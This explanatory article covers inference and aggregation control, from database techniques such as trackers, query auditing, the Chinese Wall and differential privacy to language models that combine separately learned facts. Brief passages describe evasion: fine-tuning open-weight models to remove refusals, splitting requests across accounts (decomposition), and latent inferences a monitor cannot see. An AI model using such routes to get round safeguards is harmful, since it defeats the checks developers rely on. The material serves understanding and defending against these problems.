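# Inference and Aggregation Control for AI Models: Preventing Harmful Conclusions from Harmless Facts

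## What inference and aggregation mean, for databases and for AI models

Inference and aggregation control is the part of information security concerned with facts that are harmless individually but harmful together. Someone allowed to see several facts can sometimes work out another that nobody meant to disclose. Database designers were the first to face this problem, between the 1970s and the 1990s. It has returned with large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and answer questions in ordinary language. A developer may want such a model to help with biology or bookkeeping without supplying a dangerous procedure or a confidential figure that the harmless material implies.

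*NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey of database research by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes inference and aggregation from other security failures. The leak comes from what the data mean, so it can occur even when every security control on the system works.

### Inference: a salary from two totals

Suppose the accounts office at a firm called Harrow Tiles will tell any employee a department's total yearly pay, but never the pay of one person. In March, the design department has eleven people and a total of 620,000. In April, it has twelve people and a total of 671,000, and everyone knows the newcomer is Ms Ilves. Any employee can subtract one total from the other and learn that Ms Ilves earns 51,000.

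This is called inference, which means deriving a protected fact from facts one is allowed to have. An inference channel is a set of permitted facts together with the rule or background knowledge that leads from them to the protected one. Here, the channel consists of the two totals, the news of who joined, and the rule that a total is the sum of its parts. Each fact in the channel is called a supporting fact. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo classify this as an indirect attack, because the attacker uses statistics instead of asking for the salary directly.

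The subtraction also assumes that nobody else's pay changed in April, which neither total shows. If each of the other eleven might have had a rise of up to 1 per cent, their salaries now total between 620,000 and 626,200, so Ms Ilves earns between 44,800 and 51,000. Even this range discloses a good deal more than the accounts office intended.

So inference comes in degrees, and the database researchers had words for them. Ashby and colleagues report a division of inference channels into deductive, abductive and probabilistic ones. The salary channel is deductive if the firm has announced a pay freeze, since the figure then follows by strict proof. It is abductive if the proof goes through only once the snoop assumes a freeze. It is probabilistic if he ends up with a likely value, and the likelihood is higher than the firm would accept. The same survey gives a measure by Denning and Morgenstern.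 Write H(y) for the uncertainty about a protected fact y, in the sense of information theory, and Hₓ(y) for the uncertainty that remains once someone knows x. Then

INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y)

is 0 when x gives away nothing about y, and 1 when x settles it. Denning and Morgenstern pointed out two weaknesses themselves. In practice it is hard or impossible to put a number on Hₓ(y). And the measure ignores the labour of drawing the inference: an encrypted message usually determines its plain text, since one could try every key, but hardly anyone has the time.

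Goguen and Meseguer, also in the survey, defined the problem in terms of the deductive closure of a set of facts, which is everything that follows from those facts under given rules. A database has an inference problem when the closure of the facts a user is allowed to see includes a fact the user is not allowed to see. They noted that for most rule systems of interest, no procedure can always determine whether a given fact is in the closure. A search will find a derivation if one exists, but may run forever if none does.

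### Aggregation: a directory and its entries

Aggregation is when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it, even if no new fact is derived. For example, the receptionist at Harrow Tiles will give any caller the job title and extension of anyone they name. She would not hand over the whole staff directory, because a rival's recruiter could work through it in a weekend, even though no entry in it is secret.

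The standard example in the literature is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the book as a whole is classified. Ashby and colleagues ask what such a rule is meant to protect, which might be the size of the agency, the strength of each office, or the identity of people with special skills. Until someone answers that, nobody can say how many pages are too many to release. The same problem arises with their invented company, where any one employee's degree is open but the degrees of all employees together are restricted, because they would point to the technologies the company is working on. They consider starting the restriction at ten employees, ten per cent of employees, everyone on one project, or everyone with blue eyes, but offer no answer. Some researchers thought such policies unsound from the start.

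A different problem, also called aggregation, is much easier to handle. A firm may disclose the names of its staff and the list of salaries it pays, but keep confidential which salary belongs to whom. A database designer can put the pairs in a separate table and restrict access to it. This method doesn't work when facts are sensitive only because many of them have been collected together.

According to the survey, inference is a weakness of a system, and aggregation rules are often a policy for guarding against it. The agency restricts the telephone book largely because it fears what a reader could infer from it.

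### Classification by compilation

The US government has a rule of this kind for official secrets. Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The same sentence appeared in the earlier Executive Order 13292, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted it when reporting that the Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations. Read strictly, the rule covers inference more than aggregation, because a compilation does not qualify by size alone.

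Specialists disagreed about whether such a rule makes sense. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which first appeared in 1992 in a periodical for classification managers, argues against it. If the items are open, an adversary can collect them and prepare the same compilation, so the secrecy costs money and protects nothing. A second argument is that each item is unclassified because its release does no damage, so the total damage from releasing any number of them is also zero.

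The arithmetic assumes that damage adds up item by item, which is the point in dispute. The two payroll totals do damage only when combined. The article has a better argument, which it takes from the US Department of Energy and calls the keystone principle. Under this principle, nobody may divide classified information so finely that every piece is unclassified. If the unclassified pieces together reveal the classified information, someone made a mistake about a piece, and the remedy is to protect at least one of them. Harrow Tiles would have to hold back one of its totals. Attempts to remove supporting facts from an AI model rest on much the same reasoning and face the same difficulties. Somebody has to find the right piece, and some pieces are already public and can't be withdrawn, as Ashby and colleagues observe of databases.

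The article makes one exception, for compilers who add substance by choosing items with expert judgement or commenting on them. Their compilations may deserve protection of their own. A language model that selects, orders and explains items would often meet that test.

### The mosaic theory in court

American courts call this idea the mosaic theory, because the tiles of a mosaic form a picture only when put together. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court accepted that an item that looks trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone who knows the wider context. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) helped establish the theory in national security cases. Agencies have used it mostly to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that gives the public access to government records.

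*Classification of Compilations of Information* describes a 1976 federal court case over an index of Defense Department research reports. Each title was unclassified, but the department had begun to classify the index because it showed the direction of military research. The court ordered the department to release every unclassified entry, which in effect meant the whole index, but it did not rule on whether the department had been wrong to classify it.

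A later case had the opposite outcome. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government detained more than 700 people on immigration charges, and others on criminal charges or as witnesses. Several groups asked for their names. The Justice Department replied that the complete list would let terrorist groups piece together the course of the investigation, whatever any single name might show. The trial court rejected this argument because, in its view, the exemption the department relied on required it to assess each disclosure, and a mosaic argument could not justify a blanket refusal. In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Sentelle, 2003), the appeals court reversed that ruling over one dissent. It let the department, which had already published several of the names, withhold the names of all the detainees and their lawyers.

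Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the theory as a description of the world from its use as an argument, which is how people usually offer it. The description is uncontroversial, since insignificant facts do become significant when combined. Davis, a scholar of government secrecy, told Defense Media Network that a range of agencies were increasingly using the theory. He contends that it is ambiguous enough to justify withholding almost anything an agency deems dangerous.

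That objection seems right as far as it goes. Nearly every fact can reveal something sensitive when combined with some other fact, and an official who invokes the mosaic in general terms does not have to show the combination. A claim that others can check would name the protected fact and at least sketch the channel that leads to it. AI developers can make the same mistake. A model that withheld every fact that might contribute to some harm would have to withhold most of chemistry.

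### What changes with a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights using a large amount of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or to give it a speciality.

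A security officer can label each row of a database, but nobody has a comparable list of what a model has learned. That information is spread across the model's weights in a form that researchers can only partly read, and developers mostly find out what it includes by prompting the model. The keystone principle, which is to protect one of the pieces, is therefore hard to apply to a model.

A conventional database also leaves most of the reasoning to its users. The accounts office supplied two totals, and a curious employee did the subtraction. A language model can do the subtraction too, and it can draw on general knowledge. According to Ashby and colleagues, many database researchers deliberately excluded such knowledge by adopting a closed-world assumption, under which both the premises and the conclusion had to be in the database, though a real adversary would also use common sense and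 knowledge of the trade. The survey also reports that a general solution is impossible, because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. It lists artificial intelligence as a neighbouring discipline whose goal is to infer new facts. Language models, a product of that discipline, now do the database's job, and they easily do the work that Denning and Morgenstern's measure did not count.

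The users also differ. The survey treats insiders as the main threat, meaning employees with accounts and permission to see some of the data. A public chatbot takes any question, in any wording, from strangers, and its developer does not know what they want or what they already know.

### Three places where facts can meet

In an invented example, Mira is the mother of Tomas, and Tomas is the father of Ada. These two facts are open, but the fact that Mira is Ada's grandmother is protected.

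A model can combine the two facts internally and name Ada's grandmother, even if each fact was in a different training document and neither is in the question. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts that were learned in training and are not in the prompt. The prompt is the text the model can read when it answers.

Both facts can also appear in the prompt. For example, a user pastes in a letter that mentions Tomas's mother, and a search tool returns a school record that names Ada's father. Deleting both facts from the training data would not help, because the model receives them after training. One fact can also come from the weights and the other from a document.

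The facts can also be combined outside the model. Someone might ask on Monday who Tomas's mother is, ask on Thursday from another account who Ada's father is, and put the answers together on paper or give them to a second model. Splitting one purpose across several requests that each look harmless is called decomposition. The developer sees at most the separate requests, and if one of the facts came from a library, there is no request for that fact to see.

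### Controls before release and controls in use

Ashby and colleagues divided the remedies for databases into design techniques, which set the structure and labels before any queries are made, and run-time mechanisms, which restrict or alter answers as queries arrive. Two of the better-known ways to limit what answers reveal are query auditing, which checks a new query against earlier answers, and differential privacy, which adds measured noise to statistics.

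Controls for models can be divided the same way. Design-time controls change a model's data, weights or capabilities before release. For example, data filtering removes selected material before the model learns from it, and unlearning removes selected knowledge from a trained model. Runtime controls, such as refusals, limits, filters, monitoring and access restrictions, apply while the model is in use. Some harmful combinations remain possible after design-time removal, and developers can address these only with runtime controls.

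Refusal, in which the model declines to answer, counts as a runtime control. Developers train the model to refuse before release, but the knowledge stays in the weights and the refusal takes effect only when a request arrives. Another common runtime control is the safety classifier, usually a separate model that checks requests or answers and flags or blocks those it classifies as harmful.

How effective a runtime control is depends on who holds the model's weights. If the weights are closed, the developer keeps them on its own or a partner's computers, and people use the model through a website or programming interface, where the developer can add classifiers and monitors. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model, run it without the classifiers, and fine-tune it to remove the refusals. The developer can't monitor those users' requests, so any protection that remains has to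 be in the weights themselves.

To test whether removal has worked, researchers often use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions ask for knowledge close to the hazardous kind, as a proxy for it, so their makers could publish them. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25 per cent, and a model that drops to that level after treatment no longer shows the knowledge being tested. But the questions mostly test one item of knowledge at a time, so a low score does not measure what the model could still derive from the items it kept.

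## How databases block inferences at design time and at query time

A database designer starts with a schema, a complete list of the kinds of fact in the system. It gives every table, every column, and the links from rows in one table to rows in another. In 1988 Thomas Hinke proposed using a program to search the schema for inference channels.

### Searching the schema for a second path

Suppose Harrow Tiles wants to hide which of its painters works for which client, because a rival might poach both. It restricts access to the table that pairs painters with clients. But the workshop needs a table of painters and their project numbers, and the drivers need a table of project numbers and clients, so both are open to all staff. Anyone can look up a painter's project in one table and that project's client in the other, and so learn which client the painter works for.

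Hinke's method, as Ashby and colleagues describe it, treats the schema as a graph. Painters, projects and clients are nodes, and each table that relates two of them is a link with a security label. A program starts at one end of a protected link and looks for another route to the other end. If every link on that route is open, the labels are inconsistent and there may be an inference channel. Binns developed a similar search because nobody can keep every combination of tables in a large database in mind.

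SRI International, a research institute, built a prototype called DISSECT that ran such searches. It followed foreign keys, which are columns that point to rows in another table. It could also flag columns that hold the same type of data, since a user could match their values even if nobody had meant the tables to be joined. DISSECT couldn't determine whether two paths mean the same thing. For example, painters and clients are also connected through the buildings they have both entered, but that path doesn't show who works for whom. A person had to review the results and decide which were real channels.

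AERIE, a project at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, required analysts to name the sensitive fact before looking for paths to it. Hinke, Delugach and Chandrasekhar, who worked there, later published a much faster search that uses only the schema and its functional dependencies. A functional dependency is a rule that one value determines another, as when a project number determines the client.

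### Closing the path

The database designer closes a path by restricting at least one link on it, applying the keystone principle from the previous section. For example, Harrow Tiles could let only the drivers see the clients' names. DISSECT's users could score how undesirable each possible restriction was, and the program then looked for the set of restrictions with the lowest total score that closed all the channels they had selected.

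The choice is harder when sensitive combinations overlap. Ashby and colleagues give an example from Lin's work, in which four collections are each sensitive only when complete: {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}. Restricting A and F keeps all four incomplete and leaves the other eight items open. Restricting C and F works equally well, so the owner can leave open whichever of A and C is more useful.

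Su studied channels that arise from functional dependencies and proved that closing them while keeping as much data as possible available is NP-complete, so no known method finds the best choice of what to restrict in every large schema in a reasonable time. Binns also warned that restricting an item can open apparently new channels.

Splitting the data, as in the earlier example of names and salaries, has fewer drawbacks. Denning and Lunt both proposed it. If the database enforces security labels, any result that draws on the restricted table automatically gets that table's label. But splitting protects only the direct association. Harrow Tiles had put its painter–client pairs in a separate table, and the second path bypassed that table.

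### What a search of the schema misses

A schema shows the rules that hold for any data the tables might contain, but not the patterns in the data they contain now. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* gives the example of job titles. A title does not determine a salary in general, because two vice-presidents may earn different amounts, but it may in junior jobs where everyone with the title gets the same pay. A program has to examine the rows to find such a pattern, and check again when they change.

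Outside knowledge is a bigger problem. A driver who has seen a painter's van at a client's hotel can make the inference without either of the open tables. Searching the schema won't find this inference channel, because one of the facts it depends on was never in the database.

Marks, also cited in the survey by Ashby and colleagues, found a partial answer. Suppose people in the trade know that only one hotel chain orders a certain green glaze. Every order for that glaze in the database will then list that chain as the client. A program can look for this pattern without being given the reason for it. If the orders list several clients, a snoop can't soundly infer the client from the glaze alone, whatever they know about hotels.

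This guarantee is surprisingly strong, but it applies only when the facts at both ends of the reasoning are in the database. It also covers only conclusions that follow with certainty, so a rival could still learn something useful, such as that nine in ten green orders go to the same chain. Many patterns are coincidences, so a designer who closed every possible channel would restrict a lot of harmless data.

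Researchers kept collecting inference channels long after these tools appeared. *The Inference Problem* (Farkas and Jajodia, 2002) surveyed the field again, and *A systematic literature review of inference strategies* (Woodall and Brereton, 2010) found 127 strategies in 63 sources.

### Limits on the size of a query

Other controls apply when someone queries the database. Many were developed for statistical databases, which give out totals, averages and counts but not individual records. The simplest is a minimum query-set size. For example, the database might refuse to give any total that covers fewer than five people.

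Overlapping totals defeat this rule. If ten salaries total 500,000 and nine of them total 450,000, the tenth is 50,000, although both queries were well above the minimum. The administrator can add a maximum, so that nobody can ask about nearly everyone and subtract the answer from the grand total. But this doesn't work either. Suppose Harrow Tiles has 40 employees and answers only queries that cover between 5 and 35 of them. A snoop who wants Ms Ilves's salary asks for four totals:

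| People covered | Number | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-floor staff | 18 | 900,000 |
| All other staff | 22 | 1,150,000 |
| Ground-floor staff and Ms Ilves | 18 | 900,000 |
| All other staff and Ms Ilves | 23 | 1,201,000 |

The first two totals add up to the whole payroll, 2,050,000. The last two add up to the payroll with Ms Ilves's salary counted twice, 2,101,000. The difference, 51,000, is her salary. The snoop did not need to know which floor she works on. Denning, Denning and Schwartz called such sequences of innocent-looking queries "trackers". According to Ashby and colleagues, this earlier work showed that trackers can always recover the answers to restricted queries.

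The administrator could also limit how much queries overlap. Suppose each query must cover at least k people, and no two queries may share more than r people. To isolate one salary, the snoop has to cancel out at least k − 1 others in the same total. Each further query can cancel at most r of them, so he needs at least 1 + (k − 1)/r queries. If k is 10 and r is 1, he needs at least ten queries instead of two. This slows him down but makes the database much less useful, because the firm can no longer publish both its total payroll and the total for a department.

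### Auditing the history of queries

*Secure Databases* (1979) describes a user's knowledge as a set of facts that begins with what the user already knows and grows with each answer. The database is compromised once the set includes a fact the user is not allowed to know. A query auditor checks each new query against this set.

For totals, the check is a matter of linear algebra. Each answer is an equation in which the salaries are the unknowns. In the example of the ten salaries, the equations are

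s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀ = 500,000
s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉ = 450,000

The answers to both queries together reveal s₁₀, although neither answer alone reveals any one salary. The auditor would therefore answer whichever query came first and refuse the other. A stricter auditor also prevents users from narrowing a salary to a small range, such as 44,800 to 51,000 in the earlier payroll example. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* treats this stricter auditing as a problem in linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values that a set of constraints allows. It reports that existing auditors used too much time and memory on arbitrary queries.

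*Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) applies auditing to collections such as the staff directory. The owner defines a sensitive collection and sets a threshold, and the program counts how much of the collection each user has seen. Ashby and colleagues explain that the program counts distinct rows, so looking up the same extension twice counts once. It also checks for equivalent descriptions. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a limit on listing the people in Building 1 must also apply to listing those in Division A. The method handles only one table at a time and only simple conditions such as "building = 1". It also needs someone to choose the threshold, which was the difficulty with the agency's telephone book.

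History-based auditing also has practical weaknesses. The record of past queries keeps growing, and if the administrator deletes old entries, an attacker can wait and then start again. Ashby and colleagues add that auditing does not deal with collusion, in which two employees each ask for one total and combine the answers. The administrator could treat all users as one person, but then a few employees who ask many queries could use up the safe ones for everyone.

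### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) described a simpler use of access history, based on the rule that a financial analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. The UK Stock Exchange's requirements on this had the force of law.

In their model, the system sorts files by company and sorts companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks or oil companies. A new analyst may open any file, but once she has read about one oil company, the system blocks her access to files on every other oil company. She may still read more about the first company, and she may also read about a bank. The system records which files each user has read in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. It does not have to work out what the files imply, so it avoids most of the difficulty of auditing.

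A rule about reading doesn't stop an analyst from copying the contents of Oil Company A's file into a bank's file, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B could see them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule about writing. An analyst may write to a company's file only if she cannot read confidential data about any other company. Taken literally, this rule prevents an analyst with two clients from writing to either client's files.

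The model also affects staffing. Covering all five car manufacturers in a class takes at least five analysts. If all five analysts have chosen Oil Company A, none of them may read about Oil Company B.

Brewer and Nash let everyone read sanitised data, from which the firm has removed anything that would identify a company. They acknowledged that a reader might still infer the source, but assumed that sanitising works, as they said it had in practice. The textbook chapter *Inference Control* is much less confident, and calls anonymisation an "aspirational term".

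*Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* says that Lin found a major flaw in the Chinese Wall model's original proof in 1989: competition does not sort companies into separate classes. An insurer may compete with both a bank and a pension fund that do not compete with each other. Brewer and Nash argued that the standard military model, which gives users and files fixed labels, cannot fully express their policy, because fixed labels do not record what someone has already read. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, replied with a way to enforce the policy using a lattice, the ordered system of labels on which the military model relies.

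### When a refusal gives the secret away

Auditors and walls work by refusing requests, but a refusal can itself disclose information. Suppose three employees have different scores, a, b and c, and the database has already revealed that the highest is 9. A snoop now asks for the higher of a and b.

If the true answer is 7, giving it would show that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. If the true answer is 9, giving it shows only that c is lower than 9, so the auditor answers. The auditor therefore refuses only when c is 9, and a snoop who knows how the auditor works learns c from the refusal meant to protect it.

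*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* gives a similar example about someone's age. The policy is to reject a query if the answer would let an attacker assign a probability above 0.15 to the person's true age. If only one age could trigger the rejection, an attacker who sees the rejection learns the person's age.

A database that holds both secret and open rows can also leak secrets when someone adds data. An employee without clearance might try to register a project under a number that a secret project already uses. If the database rejects the duplicate, he learns that the secret project exists. Denning and colleagues proposed accepting both rows and treating the security label as part of the number, a technique called polyinstantiation.

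Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* distinguishes offline auditing, which checks for breaches after the database has answered queries, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each new query. An online auditor's refusals can reveal information if it uses the true answer to decide whether to give it. Offline auditing can't leak information this way because it doesn't refuse queries.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a fix in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Their auditor decides using only the new query and the earlier queries and answers, which the user already has. The user can therefore work out in advance whether it will refuse, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example of the three scores, the auditor considers every set of scores consistent with a maximum of 9. In some of them, the higher of a and b is less than 9 and the answer would expose c, so the auditor always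 refuses the query, even when a is 9 and the answer would be harmless.

The drawback of this method is that it can refuse many harmless queries. Suppose the snoop adds a fourth employee, d, and asks for the highest of all four scores. An answer above 9 could only be d's score, so the auditor has to refuse this query too, even though d's score may be ordinary in most cases. Totals are easier to audit. If salaries can be any number, whether a set of totals exposes someone depends only on which people each total covers. The linear-algebra check doesn't need the new answer, so it is already simulatable. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* takes a different approach by working out what each refusal reveals and including it in later decisions.

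### Noise and the privacy budget

An administrator can also give slightly inaccurate answers, as the US Census Bureau did by publishing a separate, altered copy of its data. According to Ashby and colleagues, the Bureau's methods included releasing only a sample, merging records so that income appeared for five-year intervals instead of every year, rounding figures and inserting bogus records. An administrator who uses these methods still has to work out how much inaccuracy is enough to block an inference.

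Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that a user who asks enough questions can recover most of a database's secret values even if every answer is slightly wrong. Suppose a database holds one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each person, and a user can ask how many people in any group have a 1. Each answer may be wrong by up to E. After asking about every possible group, the user finds a list of bits that fits all the answers to within E. For any group, the count from this list and the true count differ by at most 2E, because each is within E of the same answer. Consider the group of people whose true bit is 1 but whose bit on the user's list is 0. The true count is the size of the group and the list's count is zero, so the group has at most 2E members. The same is true of the opposite mistake, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the user gets at least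 960 bits right.

Asking about every group would take 2ⁿ queries, which is impossible for any sizeable database. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker can recover nearly every bit with roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen queries and a practical amount of computing. A database that answers many queries must therefore add substantial noise to prevent attackers from reconstructing nearly all its records.

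Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, turns this into a rule. A randomised method M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) limits the loss of privacy. When ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person makes any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. This limit holds whatever an attacker already knows, so differential privacy can deal with outside knowledge in a way that a schema search can't.

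The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the standard method gives a count that is off by about 1 on average. If salaries can go up to 100,000, a salary total at the same ε needs noise averaging about 100,000. That is around 5 per cent of Harrow Tiles's whole payroll, which may be acceptable, but about 15 per cent of the design department's total of 671,000, which makes that total much less useful. The same noise hides Ms Ilves's salary of 51,000, as intended.

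An attacker could ask the same question a hundred times and average the answers to remove most of the noise. Differential privacy accounts for this through composition: the total privacy loss from a series of answers is at most the sum of their individual losses, ε. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 each have a total loss of up to 1, which means one person's record could make a given set of answers up to about 2.7 times as likely. Tighter bounds exist for long series if one accepts a small chance that the guarantee fails. With either kind of bound, the administrator sets a limit on the total loss, called the privacy budget, and stops answering when it is reached.

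### Which assumptions fail for language models

These methods assume that someone can list the protected facts and the facts that might reveal them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so anyone removing the facts that support a conclusion has to estimate what the remaining facts imply.

Differential privacy needs less of this, but it protects only individual records. If a survey shows that designers at tile firms earn about 50,000, readers can guess Ms Ilves's salary whether or not she took part, and differential privacy allows this. A dangerous chemical procedure is usually general knowledge of this sort. It may appear in many documents, and limiting any one document's influence would not keep a model from learning it.

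The auditors also depended on a fixed query language. A program can work out every possible answer to "the higher of a and b" because the answer must be a number. People can phrase questions to a chatbot however they like, and it answers in prose, which may reveal part of a fact or only hint at it. An auditor for such answers would have to understand what they imply, although researchers have tried to bound the leakage statistically instead.

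A model's refusal can still reveal the answer if the model declines to confirm a guess only when the guess is right. A developer can avoid this by having the model refuse every guess on the subject, right or wrong, but like simulatable auditing, this also means refusing some harmless questions.

Finally, auditing and the Chinese Wall only work if the system can identify who is asking. Brewer and Nash counted only what a user had read on the system itself, which made sense for a financial firm with a few dozen analysts. But someone using a public chatbot can open a second account or ask a different company's model, and the developer of an open-weight model has no query history to audit.

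## How a language model connects facts it learned separately

A developer who deletes a hazardous fact from the training data needs to know which of the remaining facts a language model can combine, and how reliably. Researchers have studied this mostly by teaching models invented facts and then asking questions that require several of them to answer.

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, notes that out-of-context reasoning can happen during training or while the model computes its answer. He gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer immediately, the model must connect Swift to 1989 and 1989 to Camilo José Cela without writing the year down.

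### An unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could rebuild a censored fact from hints scattered across its training documents. In their best-known experiment, the censored fact was the identity of a city. They labelled Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of short documents about where City 50337 lies relative to known cities. No single document identifies Paris. One, for example, gives the city's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which places it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from a second known city narrows the circle to two points, and a third distance normally leaves only one.

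The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, so that the model could not pick a near neighbour, and added noise to the distances so that it could not match them to figures it remembered. They hid São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos in the same way, with 5,045 training examples per city, and repeated the procedure on ten copies of GPT-3.5. Then they asked the models what each city was, without giving distances in the prompt or letting them reason in writing.

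On average, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a typical food of the city from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent.

Results on other kinds of patterns varied more. After training on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, GPT-3.5 could often write the definition of a function such as x + 14 and, in a separate run, x + 883. It struggled with more complicated formulas and was only slightly better than the baseline at applying one learned function to the output of another. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, it identified the pair more often than chance but did poorly overall.

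A task with biased coins shows how much evidence a model can pool. Each training example showed only individual flips, but it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Although the models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, the researchers could use them to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

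Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city and coin tasks. They concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the hidden facts during training, instead of recalling examples when questioned. If so, the weights already contain the conclusion when the model is released. A user can get it with one plain question, and a monitor sees no sign that the model inferred it.

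GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers ran on both, although the two models may differ in more than size. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to connect separately learned facts into dangerous knowledge, which would take much more complex reasoning. Their training sets also contained only relevant clues, whereas real training data mixes any clues with unrelated text. These cautions are sensible, but the 56 per cent figure comes from a model that was already old in 2024.

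### What newer models infer

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly looked for new kinds of inference, and few of their results can be compared with the 56 per cent. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested whether a model that had learned descriptions of fictional chatbots could recognise a chatbot from its behaviour. GPT-4o showed evidence of this for one of three chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed none.

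In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on statements such as a < b and b < c, then asked how a and c compare. This set-up resembles an inference channel in a database. The models' performance varied with the complexity of the task. The paper also introduces a technique that trains only the model's representations of the new symbols and leaves the other weights unchanged.

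Other work concerns general traits that a model picks up from narrow training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several such studies by Betley and colleagues. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could describe its own code as insecure. Another, trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds, began to behave in general as if it were from that century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that called themselves risky after being trained to choose risky options.

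None of those training documents states the trait, so a filter that checks each one for explicit statements would miss it. But "I am risky" is a single broad trait that all the examples point to, while a hazardous procedure consists of many specific details, each of which may have left only a few traces in the data. These studies make it hard to dismiss the ability as a quirk of GPT-3.5, but they don't show whether a current model could rebuild a specific technical fact from ordinary pretraining text.

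### Joining two facts without writing anything down

Deduction is easier to test than this gathering of clues. To name Ada's grandmother in the earlier family example, a model must connect Ada to her father, Tomas, and Tomas to his mother, Mira. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning and Tomas the bridge entity. The model can write "Ada's father is Tomas" before it answers, which is chain-of-thought reasoning. If it answers immediately, it must do both steps internally.

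Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that models were far better at combining two facts when they wrote out the intermediate step. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on invented marriages and birthplaces, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, but the two facts about a couple never appeared in the same document. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included the combined question (where was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, so that the models could learn how to join two facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 couples.

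The models had learned the individual facts, and they did well on the combined questions when they could write out the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance.

The order in which a model looks up facts probably doesn't explain the failure. A model computes an answer by passing numbers through a series of layers, and facts tend to sit in particular layers. If Hay's birthplace sits in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model computes Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. But chance alone should have put about half the facts in a workable order, and when the researchers trained the marriages into the early layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into the later ones, the model still couldn't join them. Training the model to represent the spouse's name partway through the computation didn't help either.

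Putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt did help. The models could also combine an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, and then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly, or roughly three in ten of those for which it knew both facts.

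So a model can silently combine a new fact with one it learned in pretraining, even though it did not combine two new facts from separate documents. Balesni and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. They suspected that a model learns to represent Hay differently when "Hay" is the answer than when Hay is the subject of a question. The representation of Hay that the model gets by looking up Russ's marriage would then not work as input for looking up Hay's birthplace.

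### Why the second lookup fails

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports a version of this explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on made-up symbols, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The model learned every individual fact, but only some of the facts appeared in training questions that required combining them.

The model learned to answer a new combined question if the question's final fact had also come last in a combined question during training. For example, if it had trained on questions that end by looking up Tomas's mother, it could correctly answer one that reached Tomas from a child who had never appeared in such a question. If it had learned the fact about Tomas's mother only in isolation, its accuracy stayed near chance, however long it trained.

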